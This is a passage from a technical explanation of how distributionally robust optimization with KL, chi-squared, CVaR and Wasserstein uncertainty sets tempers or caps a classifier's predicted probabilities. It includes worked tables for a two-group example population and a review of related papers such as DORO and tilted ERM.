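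Multiplying by $\lambda$ and replacing the divergence by its limit $\rho$ gives a ceiling on the expected loss for each $\lambda$. The lowest of these ceilings is the worst-case loss itself:

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\lambda>0}\Bigl\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[e^{\ell/\lambda}\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The right-hand side is called the dual of the adversary's problem. The two sides meet because one distribution turns both inequalities into equalities. It multiplies the weight of each example by a factor that grows exponentially with the example's loss,

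$$\frac{dQ}{dP}=\frac{e^{\ell/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]},$$

with $\lambda$ set so that the divergence is exactly $\rho$. We can read $\lambda$ as the extra expected loss that the adversary would gain per unit of additional radius. At a small radius $\lambda$ is large, and all the weights are close to 1.

*RAD-TFM* (2026) proves that, with finitely many examples, exactly one $\lambda$ corresponds to each radius below $-\log s$, where $s$ is the share of the data with the highest loss. Beyond that limit, the adversary can put all the mass on those examples and cannot raise the expected loss further. For the ERM model on the reference population, those examples are the negatives in A, which are 5% of the data, so the limit is about 3.0. The radii used below are far smaller.

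### From exponential weights to a temperature

Robust training minimises the dual over the model as well as over $\lambda$. For a given $\lambda$, the model only affects $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$, which an unrestricted model can minimise at each input separately, as in ordinary training. Under log loss, $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ equals the probability reported for the actual label, raised to the power $-1/\lambda$. If the true positive rate at an input is $p$ and the model reports $f$, the term to minimise is

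$$p\,f^{-1/\lambda}+(1-p)(1-f)^{-1/\lambda}.$$

Setting its slope to zero gives

$$\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1+1/\lambda}=\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{f}{1-f}=\frac{1}{1+1/\lambda}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With any number of labels, the prediction is proportional to $p(y\mid x)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$, which is tempering with temperature $1+1/\lambda$. The temperature is the same at every input because a single $\lambda$ applies to the whole population.

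Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, reached the same predictor without any adversary. They studied a family of losses called α-loss, defined for a reported probability $f$ of the actual label as

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\bigl(1-f^{\,1-1/\alpha}\bigr),$$

and proved that its unique minimiser is the true distribution raised to the power $\alpha$ and rescaled. Substituting $\alpha=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ turns α-loss into $\lambda(e^{\ell/\lambda}-1)$, which has the same minimiser as the term above. Only $\alpha=1$, which is log loss itself, returns the true probabilities. At $\lambda=1$ we get $\alpha=1/2$, the exponential loss that Hu and colleagues used as their example of a steeper loss. In general, the steeper loss that a KL ball produces is known in advance except for the number $\lambda$.

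This result also holds for some restricted models. If the true log-odds are linear in the inputs, a logistic regression can represent the tempered log-odds too, and robust training divides all its coefficients, including the intercept, by the temperature. Otherwise, the best robust fit need not be a tempered version of the ERM fit.

Tempering leaves a prediction of 0.5 unchanged but causes large relative errors for rare events. At a temperature of 2, a true rate of 99% becomes a prediction of 91%, and a true rate of 1% becomes a prediction of 9%. For a screening programme, this ninefold overstatement of risk would matter much more than an eight-point error near 50%.

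### The reference population at λ = 1

At $\lambda=1$ the temperature is 2, which gives the same predictions as the exponential loss, 0.75 on A and 0.55 on B. The adversary then gives the four kinds of example these weights:

| Example | Share of training data | Loss | Factor | Share of worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 45% | 0.288 | 0.74 | 33.5% |
| A, negative | 5% | 1.386 | 2.23 | 11.2% |
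| B, positive | 30% | 0.597 | 1.01 | 30.4% |
| B, negative | 20% | 0.800 | 1.24 | 24.9% |

The model is calibrated on the worst-case distribution, where 75% of A cases and 55% of B cases are positive, matching the model's predictions. B's share of the population rises from half to about 55% because its labels are harder to predict and its average loss is therefore higher.

All this takes a radius of only 0.050 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. About 83% of the divergence comes from changing the labels in A, 6% from changing the labels in B, and 11% from changing the mix of kinds. A's labels are the most predictable, so making them less predictable raises the entropy most.

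On the training distribution, the robust model's ECE is 0.10. Its average prediction is 0.65, although 75% of cases are positive. Its log loss is 0.538, compared with 0.499 for ERM, but its worst-case loss over the ball is lower, at 0.632 compared with 0.679. The extra loss of 0.039 on the training distribution is all calibration error. The entropy bound of Verma and colleagues allows this error to be as large as 0.133, again more than three times its actual value.

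The temperature depends on the mix of groups in the data. If the data contained only A, the same radius would lower the prediction on A to about 0.79, a temperature of 1.6. When B makes up the other half, changing A's labels affects only half of the distribution, so the same radius allows a bigger change. If the data contained only B, the ball would include a distribution with coin-flip labels, and the model would predict 0.5. A robust risk score for one type of patient can therefore change when a hospital adds patients of another type to the training data, even if the hospital learns nothing new about the first type.

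On the full reference population, the model predicts 0.5 for everyone once the radius reaches 0.236. At smaller radii, its predictions for A and B differ, and a user who knows the temperature can undo the tempering after training.

### Tilted losses fix the temperature in advance

We could also choose $\lambda$ directly and leave the radius to follow from it. Machine-learning researchers know this method as tilted empirical risk minimization. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, replace the average loss over $N$ examples with

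$$\frac1t\log\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{t\ell_i}\Bigr).$$

With $t=1/\lambda$, this is the second term of the dual. It equals the maximum of $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\tfrac1t\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ over all reweightings $Q$ of the data. The adversary now faces a penalty on KL divergence instead of a hard limit, but still weights each example in proportion to $e^{t\ell}$. Adding $\lambda\rho$ and minimising over $\lambda$ gives the worst-case expected loss over the KL ball of radius $\rho$.

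In finance, the same quantity is called the entropic risk measure, and *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) gives "Esscher transform" as another name for the exponential weighting. Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, use the penalised form to train networks that outline brain tumours in scans. They sample each training example with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\ell}$, where $\beta = 1/\lambda$ and $\ell$ is the most recently stored loss for that example.

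The penalised form has a practical advantage for calibration because the user knows before training that the ideal predictor's temperature is $1+t$. With a fixed radius, the temperature depends on the spread of losses in the data and is known only after the optimisation. However, even with the penalised form, a network that falls short of the ideal predictor may have a different temperature.

*To Cool or not to Cool?* (2024) applies KL-constrained DRO to the softmax and contrastive losses of large models. The word "temperature" can mislead here because in that paper it refers to the multiplier itself, which is our $\lambda$ up to a shift. A high temperature in that sense means a weak adversary, whereas a high value of $1+1/\lambda$ means a strong one.

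When $t$ is small, the tilted loss is approximately the average loss plus $t/2$ times the variance of the losses. The model reduces that variance by tempering its predictions. On the reference population at $t=1$, the loss on the negatives in A falls from 2.303 to 1.386, the loss on the positives rises from 0.105 to 0.288, and the variance over all cases drops from 0.267 to 0.079. Li and colleagues prove that, for a class of models that includes logistic regression, a small positive tilt always reduces the variance of the losses compared with ordinary training.

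They also use negative values of $t$, which give less weight to examples with high losses, for data with outliers or wrong labels. The tempering formula still holds for $t$ between −1 and 0, where the temperature is below 1 and the model becomes overconfident. At $t=-0.5$ it predicts 0.99 for A and 0.69 for B, and at −1 or below it predicts a probability of 1 for both. If random label errors have pulled the observed frequencies towards 1/2, some sharpening could bring the predictions closer to the true rates, but they would be calibrated only if $t$ happened to have the right value.

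### How the distortion grows with the radius

The next table shows how the robust model for the reference population changes as the radius shrinks from 0.05. It covers three values of $\lambda$ and gives the calibration error in terms of log loss.

| λ | Prediction on A | Prediction on B | Radius | Entropy bound | Calibration error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.551 | 0.050 | 0.133 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
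| 10 | 0.881 | 0.591 | 0.0012 | 0.025 | 0.0010 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.898 | 0.599 | 0.000013 | 0.0027 | 0.000012 | 0.0015 |

Between the last two rows, the radius falls by a factor of about 90, and the calibration error falls by almost as much. The bound and the ECE each fall by a factor of 9 to 10, roughly the square root of 90.

This is because KL divergence is approximately quadratic in small changes. If the adversary changes every probability by an amount proportional to $\delta$, the divergence is proportional to $\delta^2$, so a radius of $\rho$ allows $\delta$ up to about $\sqrt\rho$.

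ECE is the average size of the change in the predictions, so it also grows like $\sqrt\rho$. Halving the ECE requires cutting the radius to about a quarter of its value.

The calibration error in log-loss terms is the average KL divergence from the true conditional probabilities to the predictions, which *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) also uses as its measure of miscalibration. The predictions are the conditional probabilities of $Q^*$, so this is a divergence from $P$ to $Q^*$, while the ball limits the divergence from $Q^*$ to $P$. For small changes, the divergences in the two directions are nearly equal, so the error is close to the part of the radius that the adversary uses to change the labels. When the radius is small, that part is about 89% on the reference population, so the error grows in proportion to $\rho$.

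The entropy bound grows like $\sqrt\rho$ because a difference in entropy is roughly proportional to the change itself, not to its square. According to Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the worst-case loss over an f-divergence ball of small radius exceeds the average loss by about a constant times the standard deviation of the loss times the square root of the radius. For KL the constant is $\sqrt2$. The ERM model's losses have a standard deviation of 0.517, so the bound is about $0.517\sqrt{2\rho}$. This is within half a percent of the exact value in the bottom row of the table.

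The bound therefore gets looser as the radius shrinks, from 3.4 times the actual error in the top row to more than 200 times in the bottom row. Anyone who used it to pick a KL radius would pick one far smaller than necessary, at least if they only need a small log-loss error.

Robust training can shift the predicted probabilities noticeably while barely changing the log loss. At $\lambda=10$, it raises the log loss on the training distribution by only 0.001, which would be hard to detect on a validation set of ordinary size, yet the model predicts 0.88 for cases that are positive 90% of the time.

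### The closest distribution with a given entropy

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a converse to the KL calculation. If the predicted label distribution $p$ for an input has a single most likely label and gives no label a probability of zero, then among all distributions $q$ with a given entropy, the one that minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q,p)$ is a tempered version of $p$. They trace the theorem back at least to Sgarro (1978) and note that physicists have long known an equivalent fact about systems at a given temperature.

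DRO and the theorem approach the same trade-off from opposite ends. The adversary maximises entropy within a limit on the divergence, and the theorem minimises divergence at a required entropy. At a single input, both lead to maximising $H(q)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q,p)$ for some $\lambda$, when the aim is to raise the entropy. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ to the same constant gives

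$$-(1+\lambda)\log q(y)+\lambda\log p(y)=\text{constant},$$

and so $q$ is proportional to $p^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$ again.

With only two labels the theorem has little content, because any move from 0.9 towards 1/2 is a tempering with some temperature. What a KL ball adds in that case is the same temperature at every input. With three or more labels, the direction of the move matters as well. One of Mattei and Loureiro's examples starts from probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 and asks for an entropy of 0.9. The tempered distribution that reaches it has a temperature of about 2.7. Mixing the original with the uniform distribution reaches the same entropy by another route:

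| Distribution | Probabilities | KL divergence from the original | Euclidean distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempered | 0.12, 0.26, 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Mixed with uniform | 0.16, 0.20, 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The tempered distribution is closer than the mixture in KL divergence but farther in Euclidean distance. The result therefore fails for other distances, as Mattei and Loureiro point out, and an adversary limited by Euclidean distance would have no reason to temper. Tempering nearly triples the probability of the middle label, while mixing gives more probability to the least likely one.

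They also observe that tempering spreads out the prediction at each input, but not necessarily the average prediction over all inputs. The same is true of robust models, so a classifier trained with a KL ball can shift the predicted share of each class in ways that are hard to guess from the temperature alone.

### Reversing the arguments of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping its arguments gives a different set, which consists of all $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)\le\rho$. Kuhn and colleagues call it the likelihood set. If there are finitely many possible outcomes and $P$ is the empirical distribution of a sample, this set contains the distributions under which the sample has at least a certain likelihood.

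The statistical case for this set starts from the requirement that the worst-case loss be at least as high as the true expected loss. Liu and colleagues consider sets for which the probability of violating this requirement declines like $e^{-\rho N}$ with the sample size $N$, whatever the loss function. They prove that, with finitely many outcomes, the likelihood set is the smallest closed convex set with this property. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) had earlier given a related optimality result and noted that researchers had mostly used the divergence with its arguments in the other order.

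When the arguments of the divergence are reversed, the adversary maximises the expected loss over the likelihood set by multiplying the weight of each training example by an amount proportional to $1/(\nu-\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\nu$ is a constant above the highest loss in the data. These weights are not exponential in the loss, and the predictions no longer share a temperature. At the same radius of 0.050, the robust model predicts 0.73 on A and 0.55 on B. Those predictions correspond to temperatures of 2.25 and 2.00, so no single temperature would restore both true rates.

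The distortion is a little larger here than with the usual ball, but the calibration error on the training distribution, measured in log loss, is at most $\rho$ at any radius. This is because $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q^*)$, which is at most $\rho$, is the sum of two nonnegative terms, one for the mix of inputs and one for the average divergence between the conditional probabilities of $P$ and $Q^*$. The average divergence equals the model's calibration error if inputs with different true rates get different predictions, and otherwise it is an upper bound on that error. In the example the error is 0.049, close to the limit. The entropy bound does not give as tight a guarantee.

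The likelihood set can also give probability to labels that never appear in the sample, which the usual ball cannot. *From Data to Decisions* stresses this advantage. If every case in a small sample is positive, the model trained with the usual ball predicts 1 at any radius, because tempering cannot change a probability of 1. The likelihood set at a radius of 0.05 lets up to 5% of cases be negative, since $-\log 0.95\approx 0.05$, so the robust model predicts 0.95. With finite data, the usual KL ball therefore makes moderate predictions less confident but does not change predictions of exactly 0 or 1, which are the most overconfident.

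## Chi-squared balls and conditional value at risk: confidence is capped

The exponential weights of a KL ball are never zero, so even the examples that the model predicts best keep some influence on it. Other divergences let the adversary give zero weight to every example whose loss is below a threshold. Under log loss, this is equivalent to a threshold on the predicted probability of the correct label, and training stops rewarding confidence beyond it.

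### A threshold and a power

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, work with the Cressie-Read family of f-divergences,

$$\phi_k(s)=\frac{s^k-ks+k-1}{k(k-1)}.$$

Setting $k=2$ gives half the chi-squared divergence as defined earlier, so the same ball has half the radius in their units. KL divergence is the limit as $k$ falls to 1. For $k>1$, they show that the worst-case loss over a ball of radius $\rho$ is

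$$\min_{\eta}\Bigl\{(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}\;\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}\bigr]^{1/k_*}+\eta\Bigr\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Only losses above the threshold $\eta$ count. The adversary multiplies an example's weight by an amount proportional to $(\ell-\eta)_+^{1/(k-1)}$, which for chi-squared is just the excess loss. As $k$ grows, the power falls towards zero, and all the examples above the threshold end up with the same weight.

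For a given $\eta$, an unrestricted model can again minimise the objective at each input separately. If the true positive rate is $p$ and the model reports $f$ under log loss, setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{f}{1-f}=\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{(-\log f-\eta)_+}{(-\log(1-f)-\eta)_+}\right)^{1/(k-1)}.$$

The fraction in brackets is the ratio of the two labels' excess losses. When the model gives the positive label a probability above one half, that label has the smaller loss, so the fraction is below 1 and the predicted odds are closer to even than the true odds.

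At equal radii, a smaller $k$ gives a larger ball, because $\phi_k$ grows more slowly and extreme weights add less to the divergence. Duchi and Namkoong compared ERM with $k=4$, 2 and 1.5 on a simulated classification task in which 10% of labels were wrong. The most robust choice, $k=1.5$, did worst on the original distribution and best after a large shift. They used the hinge loss, so the experiment doesn't test predicted probabilities.

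### Conditional value at risk clips the probabilities

The extreme case, $k=\infty$, is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. At level $\alpha$ it is the mean of the worst $\alpha$ share of losses. (Some authors call $1-\alpha$ the level.) Its dual is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\eta\Bigl\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[(\ell-\eta)_+\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The uncertainty set contains every reweighting that multiplies no example's weight by more than $1/\alpha$. Duchi and Namkoong describe the same set as all subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. This is its main attraction for fairness, because CVaR at level 0.2 bounds the average loss of any demographic group that makes up at least 20% of the data, even if nobody recorded who belongs to which group. But the adversary may also select a subpopulation by its outcomes, which disturbs calibration.

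To see the effect on log loss, write $c=e^{-\eta}$ and suppose $c$ is above 1/2. A positive example has excess loss $\log(c/f)$ if the model predicts less than $c$, and none otherwise. For predictions between $1-c$ and $c$, both labels are above the threshold and carry equal weight, so the model minimises ordinary log loss and moves towards $p$. If $p$ is above $c$, this stops at $c$. Beyond that point the positives no longer count, and a higher prediction only adds to the loss on the negatives. The same happens at the other end, so

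$$f(x)=\min\{c,\ \max\{1-c,\ p(x)\}\}.$$

Under CVaR, the model predicts the true probability clipped to the interval from $1-c$ to $c$. If the adversary is strong enough that $c = 1/2$, the model predicts 1/2 everywhere.

On the reference population at $\alpha=0.7$, confidence is capped at 0.75. The model predicts 0.75 on A and exactly 0.60 on B. The adversary can multiply any weight by at most $1/0.7\approx1.43$.

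| Example | Share of training data | Loss | Factor | Share of worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 45% | 0.288 | 0.48 | 21.4% |
| A, negative | 5% | 1.386 | 1.43 | 7.1% |
| B, positive | 30% | 0.511 | 1.43 | 42.9% |
| B, negative | 20% | 0.916 | 1.43 | 28.6% |

Both labels in B get the maximum weight, so their ratio stays the same and the prediction remains calibrated. The positives in A are exactly at the threshold and get the remaining weight. They lose more than half their weight while the negatives in A gain only 43%, which lowers the rate on A to 0.75.

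The KL ball that gave a prediction of 0.75 on A also moved the prediction on B to 0.55, for an ECE of 0.10. The CVaR model has an ECE of 0.075, all of it from A. Its worst-case loss over the CVaR set is 0.641, compared with 0.668 for the ERM model, but its loss on the training distribution is higher, at 0.535 compared with 0.499.

| α | Prediction on A | Prediction on B | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.600 | 0.013 |
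| 0.8 | 0.833 | 0.600 | 0.033 |
| 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.075 |
| 0.65 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.117 |
| 0.6 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

As $\alpha$ decreases, the cap falls slowly at first and then quickly. Below $\alpha=0.625$ it also applies to B, and the model's predictions no longer distinguish the two kinds.

Merging can start much earlier if the confident cases differ in their true rates. Suppose A consists of two equally common types, with rates of 0.85 and 0.95. At $\alpha=0.7$ the cap is still 0.75, so both types receive a prediction of 0.75, and 90% of these cases turn out positive. Relabelling 0.75 as 0.90 would calibrate these predictions, but no relabelling could separate the two types again.

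Predictions are most distorted for rare events. With the same cap, a case with a 1% risk gets a prediction of 25%, compared with 9% under the KL ball.

#### The cap depends on the whole population

If $m(x)$ is the smaller of $p(x)$ and $1-p(x)$, the requirement that the adversary's weights average to 1 fixes the cap through

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left\{1,\ \frac{m(x)}{1-c}\right\}\right]=\alpha.$$

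With only A in the data, $\alpha=0.7$ gives a cap of 0.857 instead of 0.75. With only B, the solution for $c$ would be below 1/2, so the model predicts 1/2. As with the KL temperature, adding one type of patient to the training data can change the risk scores of another type.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) likewise points out that in finite samples the observed losses determine the CVaR threshold, so the objective is not an average of any fixed per-example loss. A user therefore cannot choose $\alpha$ to get a particular confidence cap, say 0.95, without knowing how predictable the labels are.

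#### A floor under the weights

CVaR merges confident cases because the adversary can remove almost all the weight from examples the model predicts well. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes a set of reweightings that also limits how far weights can fall. If each example's weight is multiplied by a factor between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/\alpha$, the worst-case loss is $1-\varepsilon$ times the average loss plus $\varepsilon$ times CVaR.

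The same derivation for this mixture shows that clipping now affects only a band of probabilities. With $\varepsilon=1/2$ and $\alpha=0.7$, the model for the reference population leaves probabilities between 0.155 and 0.845 unchanged and predicts 0.845 for true rates from 0.845 to about 0.93. Above that band, it multiplies the true odds by a constant 0.41, so a true rate of 0.95 becomes 0.89 and 0.99 becomes 0.98. The most confident predictions are still miscalibrated, but they remain distinct.

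### Chi-squared balls shrink predictions, then cap them

For chi-squared, $k=2$ and the power in the optimality condition is 1, so the predicted odds equal the true odds times the ratio of the two labels' excess losses. The effect on the predictions depends on the sign of $\eta$.

When the adversary is weak, $\eta$ is negative. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) considers a version that penalizes the adversary by $\lambda$ per unit of divergence, in Duchi and Namkoong's units, and notes that the mean excess loss above $\eta$ then equals $\lambda$. Log loss is never negative, so when $\eta$ is below zero every loss exceeds it, and $\eta$ equals the mean loss minus $\lambda$. A large penalty therefore makes $\eta$ very negative, so the two excess losses are nearly equal and the true odds are almost unchanged.

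Suppose the radius is just large enough to bring A down to 0.75. The true odds are 9 and the predicted odds are 3, so the excess-loss ratio must be 1/3:

$$\frac{0.288-\eta}{1.386-\eta}=\frac13,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta\approx-0.26.$$

With this $\eta$, the condition for B gives a prediction of about 0.55. For $\phi(s)=(s-1)^2$, the radius is 0.12, and the result on these two kinds is almost the same as with the KL ball.

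When the radius reaches about 0.18, $\eta$ turns positive and predictions become capped. If the model predicted $e^{-\eta}$ or more for an input, the positive examples at that input would have no excess loss and therefore no weight. Any negatives there would then lower the prediction, with no positives to offset them. So the prediction stays below $e^{-\eta}$ wherever the label is at all noisy.

The next table compares four adversaries. The last two rows are for hypothetical inputs too rare to affect $\eta$, the KL temperature, or the CVaR cap.

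| True rate | KL, temperature 2 | Chi-squared, η = −0.26 | Chi-squared, η = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

At $\eta=0.2$ (a radius of about 0.25), the cap is 0.82. Unlike CVaR, the chi-squared ball keeps predictions below the cap distinct, but barely. The log-odds of 99% and 99.9% differ by 2.3, while the log-odds the model predicts for those two cases differ by only 0.2. With a finite sample and a real network, noise could easily hide a difference that small. At a radius of 0.515, the cap falls to 1/2 and the model predicts 1/2 for everyone.

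An input whose label is certain is an exception under both sets. If every case at that input is positive and $\eta$ is above zero, any prediction from the cap to 1 has no excess loss, so the robust objective is the same for all of them. In image collections where nearly every label is unambiguous, robust training therefore removes the incentive to push predictions all the way to 1, but it doesn't require them to stop at the cap.

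The choice of radius can make this problem worse. Duchi and Namkoong leave open how to choose $k$ and $\rho$ in general, but suggest two heuristics. One sorts the data by outcome, splits it into five groups, and picks the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. This may be sensible for a numerical outcome, but with yes-or-no labels the groups would mostly separate positives from negatives. On the reference population, the worst group would consist entirely of negatives, whose average loss falls steadily as the predictions approach 1/2, so the rule would pick a radius large enough to make the model useless. The other heuristic tunes on a separate sample from a badly served subpopulation, and doesn't have this problem unless someone selects that sample by outcome.

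### Penalising the variance of the loss

Tilted losses with a small $t$ penalise the variance of the losses, and chi-squared balls do something similar. When the adversary leaves some weight on every example, the worst-case loss over a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$, with $\phi(s)=(s-1)^2$, is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, use the approximation already given for tilted losses in a form that covers any smooth f-divergence. If the adversary pays a penalty of $1/\delta$ per unit of divergence, the worst-case objective for small $\delta$ is approximately

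$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\frac{\delta}{2\phi''(1)}\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell).$$

In this approximation, the divergence matters only through the curvature of $\phi$ at 1. Weak KL and chi-squared adversaries therefore have almost the same effect, which is consistent with the first two robust columns of the table. The approximation does not apply to CVaR, because its $\phi$ is flat up to $1/\alpha$ and then infinite.

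A confident prediction produces a small loss most of the time and a large one occasionally. At a single input, the losses on the two labels differ by the predicted log-odds, so their variance is

$$p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^2.$$

Under ERM, the variance is 0.43 on A and 0.04 on B. A variance penalty therefore mainly affects A, and it shrinks the log-odds towards zero.

Gotoh and colleagues, who use "calibration" in their title to mean choosing $\delta$, tested this with logistic regression on a breast cancer dataset of 569 cases, using a KL penalty. At $\delta=0.2$, the average log-likelihood on new data, estimated by resampling, improved by about 1.1% and its variance fell by about 33%. At $\delta=0.4$, the average was about the same as for ordinary logistic regression, while the variance was almost 40% lower. They prove that, for small $\delta$, the variance generally falls by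 almost an order of magnitude more than the average changes, and that the average is not guaranteed to improve.

For an unrestricted model, $\delta=0.2$ would mean a temperature of 1.2. The slight improvement on the cancer data would be consistent with a logistic regression that was a little overconfident to begin with, though the paper did not measure calibration directly.

Lowering variance does not always distort predictions. Duchi and Namkoong give the example of linear regression with squared loss and noise that is symmetric around the true line with a single peak. The true line makes large errors less likely than any other line does, so it is optimal for every f-divergence ball. With binary labels, no predictor has this property unless the positive rate is 1/2. At any other rate, raising the prediction lowers the loss on positives and raises it on negatives, and the adversary can exploit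 the asymmetry.

### Wrong labels attract the adversary's weight

Suppose now that every A case is really positive and the negatives recorded in A, which make up 5% of the data, are clerical errors. ERM predicts 0.9, which is already too low. The CVaR, chi-squared and KL adversaries that bring A to 0.75 each reduce the odds from 9 to 3 by giving a wrong label in A three times the weight of a correct one. The robust model ends up further from the truth because the adversary upweights cases with high loss, and in A those are the errors.

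Random errors across the whole population can be even more damaging. If 20% of all labels in the reference population flip at random, the observed rates become 0.74 on A and 0.56 on B. ERM still distinguishes A from B, but CVaR at $\alpha=0.7$ caps confidence at exactly 1/2 and no longer does.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found a similar difference in accuracy on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and chi-squared training were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated widely from one pass through the data to the next. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training cases in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 with the highest loss under a newly trained ERM model. Robust training became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM became only slightly less accurate, while both robust methods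 became much worse.

Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), discards the share $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses in each training batch and applies CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, adding this filter to CVaR raised accuracy on the worst of 16 groups from 66.4% to 72.2%, compared with 53.9% for ERM. Adding it to chi-squared DRO lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 83.9% to 82.2%, although Zhai and colleagues report that DORO improved both average and worst-group accuracy on all their datasets. They also selected models using a validation set with group labels, which people who use CVaR because they lack group labels would not have.

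DORO cannot distinguish a wrong label from a rare but genuine outcome. Under log loss, outcomes that contradict a confident prediction have the highest losses. Discarding the top 5% of losses on the reference population removes exactly the negatives in A. CVaR at $\alpha=0.7$ on the remaining data then predicts 1 on A and 0.6 on B. The negatives in A still have the highest losses, so the filter keeps discarding them. The prediction of 1 on A is correct if those negatives were clerical errors, but if they were genuine, the true rate is 0.9. In that case, DORO has replaced an underconfident prediction of 0.75 with an overconfident prediction of 1.

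DORO's theoretical guarantee does not cover this failure. Zhai and colleagues prove that its solution has nearly the lowest possible worst-case loss on clean data, provided that the fitted model's losses on clean data have bounded moments. A model that predicts 1 on A has infinite log loss on any genuine negative, so the condition fails here. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises the condition more generally, because robust statistics usually places such assumptions on the data distribution rather than on the fitted model's loss.

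DRO methods that avoid direct worst-case optimization can also be sensitive to outliers. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) proposes a smoother method of this kind, finds that it tends to overemphasise outliers, and adds a filter similar to DORO's.

### Calibration measurements

Zhai and colleagues reported accuracy and stability, neither of which measures whether confidence is capped. Calibration figures for a single network trained with a CVaR or chi-squared set are hard to find. The closest come from Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), who trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Each network approximated CVaR by training only on the highest-loss examples in every batch. The share of examples used varied across the networks, in even steps from 50% to 100%. On the test set, the average of the 20 predictions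 had an ECE of 0.0038 and an accuracy of 96.4%, compared with 0.0051 and 95.7% for an ordinary ensemble.

This is weak evidence about CVaR. Averaging networks changes calibration, and these networks were trained against adversaries ranging from fairly strong to none. Most CIFAR-10 images also have unambiguous labels, so the clipping formula leaves their predictions largely undetermined. The result is consistent with either a mild reduction in overconfidence or a benefit from combining more varied networks.

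The same study partly conflicts with the findings on label noise. Wang and colleagues flipped 10% or 20% of the training labels and tested whether the ensemble's uncertainty could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from other kinds of images. Training on high-loss examples still worked better than choosing examples at random. They suggest that mislabelled images have erratic losses during training, so they are not selected consistently, whereas underrepresented cases are. Even their strongest adversary kept half of every batch, a much milder setting than the 10% level Zhai and colleagues used for CVaR in stability tests on CelebA. Detecting unfamiliar images also does not require calibrated probabilities.

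## Wasserstein balls: the cost of moving inputs and labels decides the effect

Unlike the KL, chi-squared and CVaR adversaries, an adversary limited by Wasserstein distance can move inputs and flip labels. Moving inputs brings predictions for different cases closer together, while flipping labels pulls the most confident predictions towards 1/2. The relative cost of the two changes therefore matters at least as much as the radius.

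Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, charge $\|x-x'\|$ for moving an input from $x$ to $x'$, plus a fixed amount $\kappa$ if the label changes. Let $d(z,z')$ be this total cost for an example $z$ that becomes $z'$. For a ball of radius $\varepsilon>0$, the adversary's problem has the dual

$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Bigl\{\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_P\Bigl[\sup_{z'}\bigl\{\ell(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')\bigr\}\Bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

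Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. Each example moves to the point where its loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost is highest.

### Moving inputs shrinks the weights

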